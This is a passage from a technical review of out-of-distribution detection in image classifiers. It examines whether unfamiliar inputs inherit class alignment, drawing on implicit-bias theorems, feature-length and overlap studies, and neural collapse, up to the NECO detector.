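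In a linear network, weight decay would remove the part across the final weight vector. With a decay of strength λ in every layer, the difference between the two products shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), where t is the training time, instead of staying constant. As long as the weights don't decay to zero, the layers then line up exactly at a finite size, and that part vanishes. A detector that relies on leftovers from the initial weights would lose its signal.

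### What the theorem assumes

The one-line result requires two linearly separable classes, no biases, no nonlinear layers, no weight decay and infinite training time. It also requires suitable initial weights. In the 2018 paper, the initial loss must not exceed that of a network that always outputs zero, and the initial gradient must not be zero. Ji and Telgarsky use a network with two weights to show why the initial weights matter. If one weight starts as the negative of the other and the label is positive, the two stay opposite, so their product never becomes positive and the network never classifies the input correctly. The analysis in the 2020 paper starts at a later point in training, when the network already classifies every training input correctly.

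The restriction to two classes matters most for the claim about image classifiers. The argument about neighbouring layers also works with C outputs, but the final layer then responds to up to C − 1 directions instead of one. By similar reasoning, the activations of all inputs would lie in the class subspace, which is a plane for three classes. An unfamiliar input can land anywhere in that plane, including halfway between two class directions.

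Being in the class subspace guarantees very little alignment when there are many classes. With C evenly spread class directions, any vector in the subspace has a cosine of at least 1/(C − 1) with the nearest class direction. This bound is 1 for two classes, 0.5 for three, 0.11 for ten and 0.001 for a thousand. Unfamiliar inputs align perfectly in the two-class case partly because the subspace is a single line, and both class directions lie along it.

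Ji and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image network with ReLU, on CIFAR-10 and divided the largest singular value of each of the last three weight matrices by the matrix's norm. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix. The ratios were well above their lowest possible values, and they describe this in their 2018 paper as alignment "in a reduced form". The experiment measured only weights, so it doesn't show where the network maps unfamiliar images.

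### Parameters are not activations

The main theorems of the 2020 paper cover a wider class of networks, including ones with ReLU and convolutional layers. The networks must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This rules out biases and skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. Ji and Telgarsky prove that the weights of such a network, treated as one long vector, converge to a fixed direction as they grow. For networks that are smooth enough, which excludes those with ordinary ReLU, they also prove that the negative gradient of the loss converges to the same direction.

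The paper's second result, which it calls alignment, is about the angle between all the network's weights, taken together, and their gradient. It doesn't cover the angle between an activation and a class direction, so it can't show on its own that cross-entropy aligns the two. The result for deep linear networks supports that claim, but only under narrower assumptions.

The first theorem implies that, in a homogeneous network built from the usual layers, the activation of any fixed input converges when divided by the matching power of the norm of the weights. Unless the limit is zero, the direction of an unfamiliar input's activation therefore converges too, but the theorem doesn't determine which direction it approaches. Experiments suggest that convergence also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, the suitably scaled margins by which the network classifies its training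 images converged both for a version of AlexNet without biases, which the theorem covers, and for a DenseNet with biases and skip connections, which it doesn't.

### Shorter activations, or boundless confidence

Networks with nonlinear layers may treat unfamiliar inputs more like (3, −4) than like (5, −2). *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2023) proposes that training inputs and weight matrices come to occupy the same few directions, while unfamiliar inputs fall partly outside them and get shorter from layer to layer. The biases, which are the same for every input, then dominate the output. With cross-entropy, the prediction moves towards the class frequencies of the training set, which are the best prediction that doesn't depend on the input.

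To test this, Kang and colleagues rotated MNIST digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. With stronger distortion, a smaller share of the signal in the later layers lay along the main directions the next weight matrix responds to, and the output of those layers shrank. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar inputs inherit the full alignment, but it is indirect, because the distorted pictures still showed known classes and the measurement covered all the main directions of a weight matrix rather than the nearest class direction. They also report exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network.

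An earlier theorem seems to suggest the opposite. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input x by a large enough number α brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 100% as desired. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As α grows, αx eventually stays in one region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, and unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

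This growth in confidence does not require alignment. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 makes the activation 100 times longer and leaves its direction unchanged. For the first activation in the three-class example, this would raise the probability of class 1 from 39.5% to 98.2%, while the cosine would stay at 0.23. High confidence far from the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations of unfamiliar inputs are aligned with class directions.

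Cross-entropy loss alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs, give all classes nearly the same probability there, even after training with cross-entropy.

A common objection is that pixel values have limits, so a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* instead uses "far" to mean unfamiliar sets of images with pixel values in the normal range, and notes that a simple check would catch any values outside it. The theory of Kang and colleagues also covers only inputs of length at most one, which excludes the scaled inputs that Hein and colleagues study.

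The limit on pixel values does not always prevent the problem. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until ordinarily trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, each network still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. Such high-contrast noise is an extreme test, and it shows only that some valid images cause the failure. For ordinary sets of unfamiliar pictures, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* finds that this kind of extrapolation contributes less to detection failures than overlap does. Overlap occurs when familiar and unfamiliar inputs get similar activations in the last layer, as (1, 1) and (7, −7) do in the linear example.

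## Small image classifiers shown unfamiliar pictures

In a linear network, an unfamiliar input can get the same activation as a familiar one, or an activation close to zero. Both also happen in small image classifiers. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu made an early direct measurement in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network whose activation here has 64 entries, on three of the ten MNIST digits. They then showed it pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes and shoes, and recorded the length of each activation and its highest cosine with a weight vector. They also did the reverse, training on three kinds of clothing and showing the network digits.

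The table gives the ranges for the pictures they display, six familiar and four unfamiliar for each network.

| Training classes | Pictures | Length | Highest cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits | Digits (familiar) | 8.1–10.0 | 0.64–0.67 | 100% |
| Three digits | Clothes (unfamiliar) | 1.3–3.9 | 0.23–0.58 | 56–99% |
| Three kinds of clothing | Clothes (familiar) | 5.4–11.3 | 0.56–0.73 | 100% |
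| Three kinds of clothing | Digits (unfamiliar) | 2.8–5.8 | 0.06–0.56 | 60–100% |
| Clothing including ankle boots | Clothes (familiar) | 5.9–11.3 | 0.62–0.70 | 100% |
| Clothing including ankle boots | Digits (unfamiliar) | 5.6–11.8 | 0.53–0.62 | 100% |

In the digit network, every piece of clothing produces a shorter and less aligned activation than any of the digits. The separation is less clear in the clothing network. It classifies one digit with 100% confidence, and that digit's activation has a length of 5.8 and a cosine of 0.56, close to the 5.4 and 0.56 of the weakest clothing example. When the training classes include ankle boots, the network consistently assigns digits to that class, and their activations are about as long as those of real clothing and nearly as well aligned. For these digits, the claim that unfamiliar inputs inherit the alignment is close to correct, but four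 pictures per network are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The cosines for familiar inputs, 0.56 to 0.73, are below 1 partly because the activation has no negative entries after ReLU, while the weight vectors have some. With C classes, if each entry counts in favour of one class and equally against all the others, the highest possible cosine is √(1 − 1/C), which is 0.82 for three classes and 0.95 for ten. For a random direction in 64 dimensions, the largest of its cosines with three evenly spread weight vectors is about 0.13. Eleven of the twelve unfamiliar pictures exceed that, so they are more aligned than chance, but most are less aligned than the familiar ones.

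### Why most unfamiliar activations are short

Pearce and colleagues explain these results by treating the network as a filter. A convolutional filter gives its largest output when a patch of the image matches the pattern in its weights, and training tunes these patterns to features that distinguish the known classes. In a network trained on digits, a picture of a shirt produces a short activation because it contains few of the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. Any it does contain rarely occur in the combinations seen in training, so the activation also points in an unusual direction. If this explanation is right, detection should fail when an unfamiliar picture happens to contain the features of a known class, as happened when digits contained the features of ankle boots.

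They combine the two effects in a rough formula for the confidence:

1 / (1 + (C − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (1/(C − 1) + m)))

where m is the highest cosine. The formula assumes evenly spread weight vectors and the lowest plausible cosine with every other class. It also leaves out the length of the weight vectors, so it suits ranking inputs better than predicting exact confidences. For the piece of clothing with length 1.3 and cosine 0.23, it gives 56%, against a measured 61%. Raising the cosine to 0.65, as for a digit, would bring the formula's confidence to only 69%, while raising the length to 9.8 would bring it to 99.8%. In this example, the low confidence comes mostly from the short activation rather than from the poor alignment.

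Two further experiments support the filter account. In one, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but had digit-like features. In the other, they varied the number of convolutional layers in networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy soon levelled off, but out-of-distribution detection kept improving with more layers. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that the signal from distorted inputs shrinks more as it passes through more layers. However, random patterns are an easy test because they lack the edges and textures that unfamiliar photographs share with familiar ones.

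### When a lower cosine raises the confidence

The arrangement of the weight vectors also affects detection. Pearce and colleagues froze the final-layer weight vectors of a LeNet in different arrangements, trained the other layers on three digits, and used Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar data. Evenly spread weight vectors gave an AUROC of 98.9%, about the same as the 98.6% of a normally trained final layer. Three uneven arrangements gave 69.5% to 73.6%, although every network classified at least 99.2% of the digits correctly.

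When the weight vectors are evenly spread, turning an activation away from the nearest one lowers the softmax confidence. This has been proved for two and three classes, and approximately for large numbers of classes. When the vectors are unevenly spread, as with (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the confidence can rise instead. The activation (1, 0) lies along the third vector and gets a confidence of 66.5%. The activation (0.9, −0.44) has almost the same length and a cosine of only 0.90 with that vector, but it gets about 70% because it also points away from the first vector. A softmax score therefore measures alignment reliably only when the class directions are spread fairly evenly.

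### Length and angle across five data sets

Pearce and colleagues tested a larger network, ResNet-18, on whole data sets instead of a few pictures. They trained it on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each time using the other four as unfamiliar data. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over those four sets. "Softmax" here means the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. "Density" is an estimate of how common an activation is among the training activations.

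| Trained on | Length alone | Cosine alone | Softmax | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5 | 98.9 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.4 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 |
| SVHN | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 82.5 |
| Mean | 86.3 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 92.6 |

The familiar picture has the higher cosine in roughly nine out of ten pairs, compared with the five out of ten expected if familiar and unfamiliar pictures aligned equally well. The hardest case is the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, where the cosine still has an AUROC of 76.2%. These results contradict the strong version of the claim by Zöngür and colleagues but are compatible with a weaker one, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Unfamiliar inputs with cosines around 0.90 would be well separated if familiar ones reached 0.95.

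The ankle-boot failure doesn't occur in this network. Fashion-MNIST's ten classes include ankle boots, yet the ResNet-18 trained on all ten separates clothing from digits with an AUROC of 97.9% by cosine and 99.2% by length. Whether digits produce activations like those of boots therefore depends on the network and on the other classes it has to distinguish.

### Extrapolation or overlap

A softmax score can fail in two main ways here. One is extrapolation: an unfamiliar activation lies outside the training clusters but far from any class boundary, so the softmax score is high. Scaling up the input of a ReLU network is an extreme case. The other is feature overlap, as with (1, 1) and (7, −7) in the linear example.

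Pearce and colleagues use the density estimate to measure how much each contributes. The estimate is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the training activations, with as many clouds as there are classes. It gives a low score anywhere outside the clouds, including the regions where the softmax extrapolates. They therefore attribute its advantage over the softmax score to extrapolation, and whatever it still lacks to overlap:

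- loss to extrapolation = AUROC of density − AUROC of softmax
- loss to overlap = 100% − AUROC of density

On average, extrapolation lowers AUROC by 4.2 points and overlap lowers it by 7.4. The extrapolation figure also includes the effect of ambiguous training pictures, which get low confidence even though they are familiar. The paper prints the overlap loss for CIFAR-10 as 0.7%, but the density AUROC of 89.3% and the stated mean of 7.4 both imply 10.7%. The overlap loss rises from 0.5 points for MNIST to 17.5 for CIFAR-100. The paper also tests for a third possible cause, in which the softmax rounds so many probabilities to exactly 1 that it can't rank the inputs. A table caption calls this the dominant cause, but in the table it accounts for 0.0 points in the ResNet-18 networks.

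The main weakness of this method is that it counts every error of the density estimate as overlap. In the paper's results for the SVHN network with Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar set, the density estimate reaches 95.6%, so the method counts 4.4 points as overlap. But activation length alone reaches 98.6% on the same pair, so true overlap can explain at most 1.4 points.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect density estimate would not solve this. In one example, the familiar and unfamiliar data follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it treats values far below 0 as unusual although unfamiliar inputs almost never fall there. Treating smaller values as more familiar gives 92.1%,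 the best possible AUROC. The method of Pearce and colleagues would therefore attribute 14.5 points to overlap, although the best possible score loses only 7.9.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they made a Gaussian mixture fit the familiar activations worse, its detection of unfamiliar ones improved steadily. Pearce and colleagues chose their mixture's settings by AUROC, which may have limited this problem but also let the unfamiliar data influence the estimate. The 7.4 points are therefore better read as a rough upper estimate of overlap than as a measurement.

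Overlap nearly disappeared with an EfficientNetB1 that was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves, with the other four sets as unfamiliar data. The mean AUROC was 99.5% for the softmax entropy and 100.0%, after rounding, for the density estimate. The improvement can't be credited to pretraining alone, because the network and the data also changed, and these five sets look very different from one another.

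### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, similarly propose that detectors that use logits work mainly because unfamiliar pictures lack familiar features, rather than because the network has features that respond to novelty. In a DenseNet trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 entries of the activation exceeded 1 for a typical picture of a known class, compared with only 6 for a typical picture from the other four classes.

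To check that the missing features belong to the object and not to the background, they trained a classifier on eight known classes from PASCAL, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They blurred each object and recorded which entries of the activation changed. Then they split the highest logit of each of 857 pictures from seven new classes into contributions from different kinds of features. Features that respond to the object and raise the logit of the predicted class explained nearly all the variation in this highest logit. In the picture where it was lowest, these features contributed 6.2 less than their average for known pictures, and all other features together contributed 1.3 less. But in the new pictures with the highest logits, the object features that raise the predicted class's logit contributed more than their average for known pictures, so the hypothesis accounts for the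 failures as well as the successes.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- The maximum logit, which uses only features relevant to one class, should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all features. The AUROC was 88.3% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% against 54.0% on CIFAR-100.
- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
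- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more features. Adding 80 classes to a network for ten CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The Mahalanobis result is the weakest evidence. Zhang and colleagues obtained 84.2% with that score on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, so some of the gap may come from the particular networks and class splits. The blurring result is more convincing, and it also reveals a practical weakness. A detector may flag a partly hidden dog as unfamiliar, and it may miss a new object next to a familiar one because the familiar object supplies all the expected features.

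The hypothesis is about the logit, not the angle. Weakening every feature by the same factor shortens the activation without changing its angle to the class direction, which can change only if the features' relative strengths do. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports both kinds of change. Unfamiliar inputs activated the core features of the predicted class, but more weakly than familiar inputs did. Their activation was also spread more evenly across features, without the few very strong ones that familiar inputs have. This amounts to partial alignment, because unfamiliar inputs share the class's features but not its usual pattern of activation.

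### Activation length as a detector

If unfamiliar inputs lack familiar features, the length of the activation alone could serve as a score. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) builds a detector on this idea. The best layer for measuring length isn't known in advance, so the method creates artificial unfamiliar images from the training images and picks the block of layers where the activations for the two sets differ most in length. *DAVIS* (2026) finds that the maximum activation separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the mean does, which is consistent with the missing peaks in *Sparsity as a Key*.

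An activation's length is its distance from zero, but activations for unfamiliar pictures may cluster away from zero. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) finds that they concentrate near a single point and uses the distance from that point as the score. This is compatible with the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues observed. As the signals shrink, the network's biases dominate, and these need not add up to zero.

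Other measurements conflict with the rule that unfamiliar images produce short activations. *AdaSCALE* (2025), which builds on an earlier detector called ReAct, starts from the observation that unfamiliar images often produce abnormally high values in some entries of the activation. An activation can therefore lack most of the class's features and still be long because of a few extreme entries. The paper also reports that in a ResNet-50, these high values shift more under small changes to the image than those of familiar images do.

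The thesis *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) suggests that batch normalisation causes these extremes. This type of layer rescales each entry using averages and spreads recorded from the training data, which don't suit unfamiliar inputs. Replacing them with values computed from the unfamiliar images removed the abnormal entries and made the two groups much easier to separate. A deployed detector can't do this, because it would have to know beforehand which images are unfamiliar. The experiment still suggests that some of the excess length comes from how the network scales its signals rather than from the content of the picture.

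Some detectors treat a short activation as evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but short activations can cause detectors that measure distance to accept unfamiliar inputs. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis score depends strongly on activation length in some networks, including SwinV2 and ConvNeXt, and that the detector accepts short unfamiliar activations as familiar. When unfamiliar activations were shrunk to about half their length, the detector accepted all of them. It still did so when their length was zero, although a zero activation contains no class features. The remedy is to scale all activations to the same length before measuring distance. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) applies the same scaling before estimating a density and reports much better detection of far-OOD inputs.

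### Overlap in larger networks

Li and colleagues argue that overlap is a fundamental limit, because a classifier has no reason to learn features that its training classes don't require. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Any feature shared by cats and dogs is enough to tell a cat from a truck, and the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7% in detecting the dogs. Such failures are more likely when the unfamiliar class resembles a known one, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. But they can also happen without that resemblance, as when a LeNet-5 trained only on cars and trucks classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it did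 real trucks.

These small networks were built to show the failure. For ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues measured overlap with a linear classifier trained to tell familiar activations from unfamiliar ones, which they call an oracle. Real detectors don't have access to the unfamiliar data. Inputs that the oracle can't separate count as overlap, which is a stricter test than the density estimate of Pearce and colleagues. This test may still overstate the overlap somewhat, since a nonlinear classifier could separate inputs that a linear one can't.

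The oracle couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100% even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large network trained on internet-scale data. Practical detectors did considerably worse. With the same network, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 56% on ImageNet-OOD, and the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 45%.

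Much of the gap between detectors and the oracle comes from activation directions that don't help separate the two groups. In four networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar data to find those directions, and the directions chosen for one dataset didn't transfer to others. In one network, those that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for texture images and for iNaturalist. The activation may therefore contain information that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs but that a detector can't use if it has seen only familiar data.

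The much smaller EfficientNetB1 had near-perfect results, while this large network had more than 5 points of overlap, probably mostly because the unfamiliar data were different. Pets, flowers and cancer tissue have little in common, while ImageNet-OOD contains new classes of the same kinds of things that ImageNet does. Prior training can also make the unfamiliar classes more familiar to a network. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD was much better in those previously trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which its pictures come. EfficientNetB1 may have benefited in the same way, since pets were one of its unfamiliar sets and ImageNet contains many breeds of dog.

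## CIFAR classifiers trained past zero training error

Cross-entropy keeps pulling an activation towards its class direction even after the network classifies the image correctly. If training continues long enough, the last layer settles into a pattern called neural collapse, in which the activations of the training images line up almost perfectly with their class directions. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this pattern in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image networks on seven data sets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

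"Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" defines the terminal phase as the period after training error reaches zero. Some training images have wrong labels that a network may never reproduce, so the paper counts the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. Each network trained for 350 passes through the data, or 300 for ImageNet, with weight decay and the same number of images in every class.

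### Four properties of collapse

Let μ_c be the mean activation of the training images of class c, and let the global mean μ_G be the mean activation of all training images. Papyan and colleagues describe neural collapse by four properties and measure each with quantities that would be zero at full collapse.

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| The activations of each class shrink to their mean | tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means |
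| The centred class means μ_c − μ_G have equal lengths and spread out as evenly as possible | The standard deviation of their lengths divided by the average length, and the average distance of their pairwise cosines from −1/(C − 1) |
| The weight vectors become proportional to the centred class means | ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖², where W holds the weight vectors and M the centred class means |
| The network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the activation | The share of test images for which the two choices differ |

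Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts it only along the directions in which the class means differ.

Papyan and colleagues plot these measures during training instead of listing final values. The curves fall towards zero, and the spread within classes keeps shrinking well into the terminal phase. The cosine between two centred class means approaches −0.111 on CIFAR-10, −0.010 on CIFAR-100 and −0.001 on ImageNet. Collapse is less complete on ImageNet. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, note that the CIFAR-10 classes form clearly tighter clusters than the ImageNet classes in the ResNet plots.

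The measure for the weight vectors can be converted to an average cosine. Both scaled matrices have norm 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the sum of the dot products between each scaled weight vector and its scaled class mean. If the weight vectors all have the same length, and so do the centred class means, that sum is the average cosine between a weight vector and its centred class mean. A squared distance of 0.2 then corresponds to an average cosine of 0.9.

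These networks differ from the ones people usually deploy. Papyan and colleagues used no data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of the images, and kept only 600 images per ImageNet class. Their ResNet-18 reached 89.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their ResNet-152 reached 64.5% on ImageNet. Liu and Qin's more conventionally trained ResNets reach 95.1% and 76.7%. Training through the terminal phase usually raised test accuracy, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it lowered the DenseNet's ImageNet accuracy from 65.0% to 62.4%.

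### Two lines from collapse to alignment

If the spread within classes is zero and the centred class means are parallel to the weight vectors, every training activation must point along its class direction:

h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ_G)

→ 0 + λ w_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖/‖w_c‖

The first bracketed term vanishes because the activations of each class converge to their mean, and the second becomes a multiple of the weight vector. Liu and Qin state this as a theorem.

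The result concerns the activation minus the global mean. Suppose, for example, that a fully collapsed three-class network gives its classes the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction of the first class is then proportional to (2, −1, −1). Its cosine with the raw activation (1, 0, 0) is 0.82, and subtracting the global mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from the activation raises the cosine to 1. The ceiling of 0.82 that Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu derived for three-class ReLU networks therefore comes from the global mean, which can't be zero when no entry is negative.

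### What the proofs assume

Part of the explanation for collapse needs only the final layer. Papyan and colleagues build on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues from 2018, which holds the activations fixed and assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss then turns the weight vectors towards the shortest ones that satisfy

(w_y − w_k) · h ≥ 1

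for every training activation h of class y and every other class k. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the activations have already collapsed to evenly spread means, these shortest weight vectors are proportional to the means.

We can check this with three unit-length class means in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each weight vector is 2/3 of its class mean, then for an activation h of class 1, w_1 · h is 2/3 and w_2 · h is −1/3, which differ by exactly 1. A component outside the plane would lengthen the weight vectors without helping to meet any of the conditions, so the shortest solution lies in the plane.

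This theorem derives the direction of the weights from the collapse of the activations. It holds the activations fixed, so it can't explain why they collapse. The proofs that do explain the collapse treat each activation as a free variable, as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem on cross-entropy with weight decay. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reviews several such proofs, including one for cross-entropy by Lu and Steinerberger. Almost all the theory it reviews is about training images, so that theory gives no direct prediction for images outside the training set.

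### New images of known classes keep their spread

Hui and colleagues separate collapse on the training images from collapse on new images of the same classes. They measure collapse as the average squared distance of the activations from their class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five small-image data sets, including CIFAR-10, until the training loss was close to zero.

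For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio appeared to approach zero on the training images but not on the test images. The test images stayed substantially spread out in every combination of network and data set. The training images did not always collapse fully either, for example with VGG on CIFAR-10.

The expected alignment can be estimated from the ratio r of an activation's squared deviation from its class mean to the squared length of the centred class mean. If the centred class mean lies along the class direction and the deviation is at a right angle to it, the cosine between the centred activation and the class direction is 1/√(1 + r). This cosine is 0.995 when r is 0.01, 0.95 when r is 0.1, and 0.71 when r is 1. Activations for test images can therefore be well aligned with their class directions without having collapsed to their class means.

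Hui and colleagues also argue that complete collapse of test images is impossible in practice. Their definition requires complete collapse for training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to map every new image to the mean of its correct class. Ten examples would then be enough to find the best possible classification. When they raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread of the test images fell. The spread of the training images rose, but this may only be because training stopped at a fixed loss.

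Some researchers doubt that collapse describes real networks. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* cites earlier studies of activations in deep networks and the visual cortex as evidence against it. Part of this disagreement may come from treating collapse as all or nothing. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes it as a matter of degree, with signs that appear before training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards.

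Incomplete collapse helps out-of-distribution detection. If unfamiliar images landed exactly on the points of known classes, no score computed from the activation could detect them. Hui and colleagues make a similar argument about a network trained to separate the animals of CIFAR-10 from its vehicles. If the network sent every image to one of two points, no classifier using these activations could sort the images into the original ten classes with more than 20% accuracy, because it could assign only one class to each point. They tested a version of this two-class setup with eight CIFAR-10 classes. The further the network had collapsed, the worse it performed after retraining on the original classes.

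### The perpendicular mean

Two papers use neural collapse to predict where unfamiliar images go, and both predict that they will not share the alignment of the familiar ones. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth property: as training continues, the mean activation of an unfamiliar data set becomes orthogonal to the mean activation of every known class. They measure the deviation from this by

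(1/C) Σ_c |μ_c · μ_OOD| / (‖μ_c‖ ‖μ_OOD‖)

where μ_OOD is the mean activation of the whole unfamiliar set. This is the average absolute cosine between the unfamiliar mean and the class means, without subtracting the global mean from either.

They tracked the measure in a ResNet-18 and in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer fine-tuned from the official weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The familiar data were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the unfamiliar data were the other CIFAR set and the house numbers of SVHN. In all these cases the measure converged to low values, much lower in the transformer than in the ResNet. When they fine-tuned the transformer on ImageNet, the measure for the worst unfamiliar set started at about 0.2 and declined slightly. A value of 0.2 is small, but it is well above chance, since the average absolute cosine between random directions in this network's 768 dimensions is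 about 0.03.

An orthogonal mean does not show that the individual activations are orthogonal to anything. Take the class directions of the three-class example, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose that a third of the unfamiliar activations fall on each of

w1 + (0, 0, 0.3), w2 + (0, 0, 0.3) and w3 + (0, 0, 0.3)

The three class directions cancel in the average, so the mean is (0, 0, 0.3), which is perpendicular to all of them. The measure is therefore exactly zero, as the proposed property requires, even though each activation has a cosine of 0.96 with a class direction. The same happens with familiar images. Pooling all ten CIFAR-10 classes and subtracting the global mean gives an average of zero, even in a fully collapsed network where every image is perfectly aligned with its class direction.

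The counterexample requires activations with negative entries. The transformer has these, but a standard ResNet-18 doesn't, because its activations are averages of ReLU outputs. The dot products between its activations and the class means therefore can't be negative, so they can't cancel each other out. A measure of exactly zero would then mean that every unfamiliar activation is perpendicular to every class mean.

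But small values above zero are much weaker evidence. Suppose the means of 100 classes are perpendicular to one another, and each unfamiliar activation consists of one unit along one of them and one unit along an extra direction that all unfamiliar inputs share. If the inputs are spread evenly over the classes, each activation has a cosine of 0.71 with one class mean, but the measure is only 0.01. With ten classes, it would be 0.095. The measure therefore becomes less informative as the number of classes grows.

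### How Ben Ammar and colleagues address single inputs

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that if the network has collapsed and the mean of the unfamiliar activations is orthogonal to the class means, then their detection score, described below, is zero for that mean. They note that the score need not be zero for each unfamiliar input.

The published proof relies on a lemma that projecting two perpendicular vectors onto fewer dimensions keeps them perpendicular, which is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both have the projection 1 on the first axis. The proof also treats the class means as perpendicular, whereas under neural collapse the centred means of three classes are 120 degrees apart. The conclusion still holds, because after full collapse the training activations vary only along the differences between class means, and a vector perpendicular to all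 the class means has no component along those differences.

To fill this gap, they hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs form a single cluster of their own, at a right angle to the known classes. In one test, they treated the unfamiliar data as an additional class and checked whether the class means remained evenly spread. The means stayed fairly even, but this test again used only the mean of the unfamiliar data.

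Their plots of single activations are more informative. They show the CIFAR-10 transformer's activations along the two directions in which the training activations vary most. The known classes form separate clusters, while the unfamiliar images gather around the origin. If the unfamiliar activations were as long and as well aligned as the familiar ones, they would land on the clusters of the known classes, so the plots are evidence that they don't fully inherit the alignment in this network. However, the plots show only two of the class subspace's nine dimensions, and a point near the origin could also be an activation that is short but well aligned.

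### The NECO detector

The detector scores each input separately. It finds the d directions along which the training activations vary most, by principal component analysis, and computes

‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

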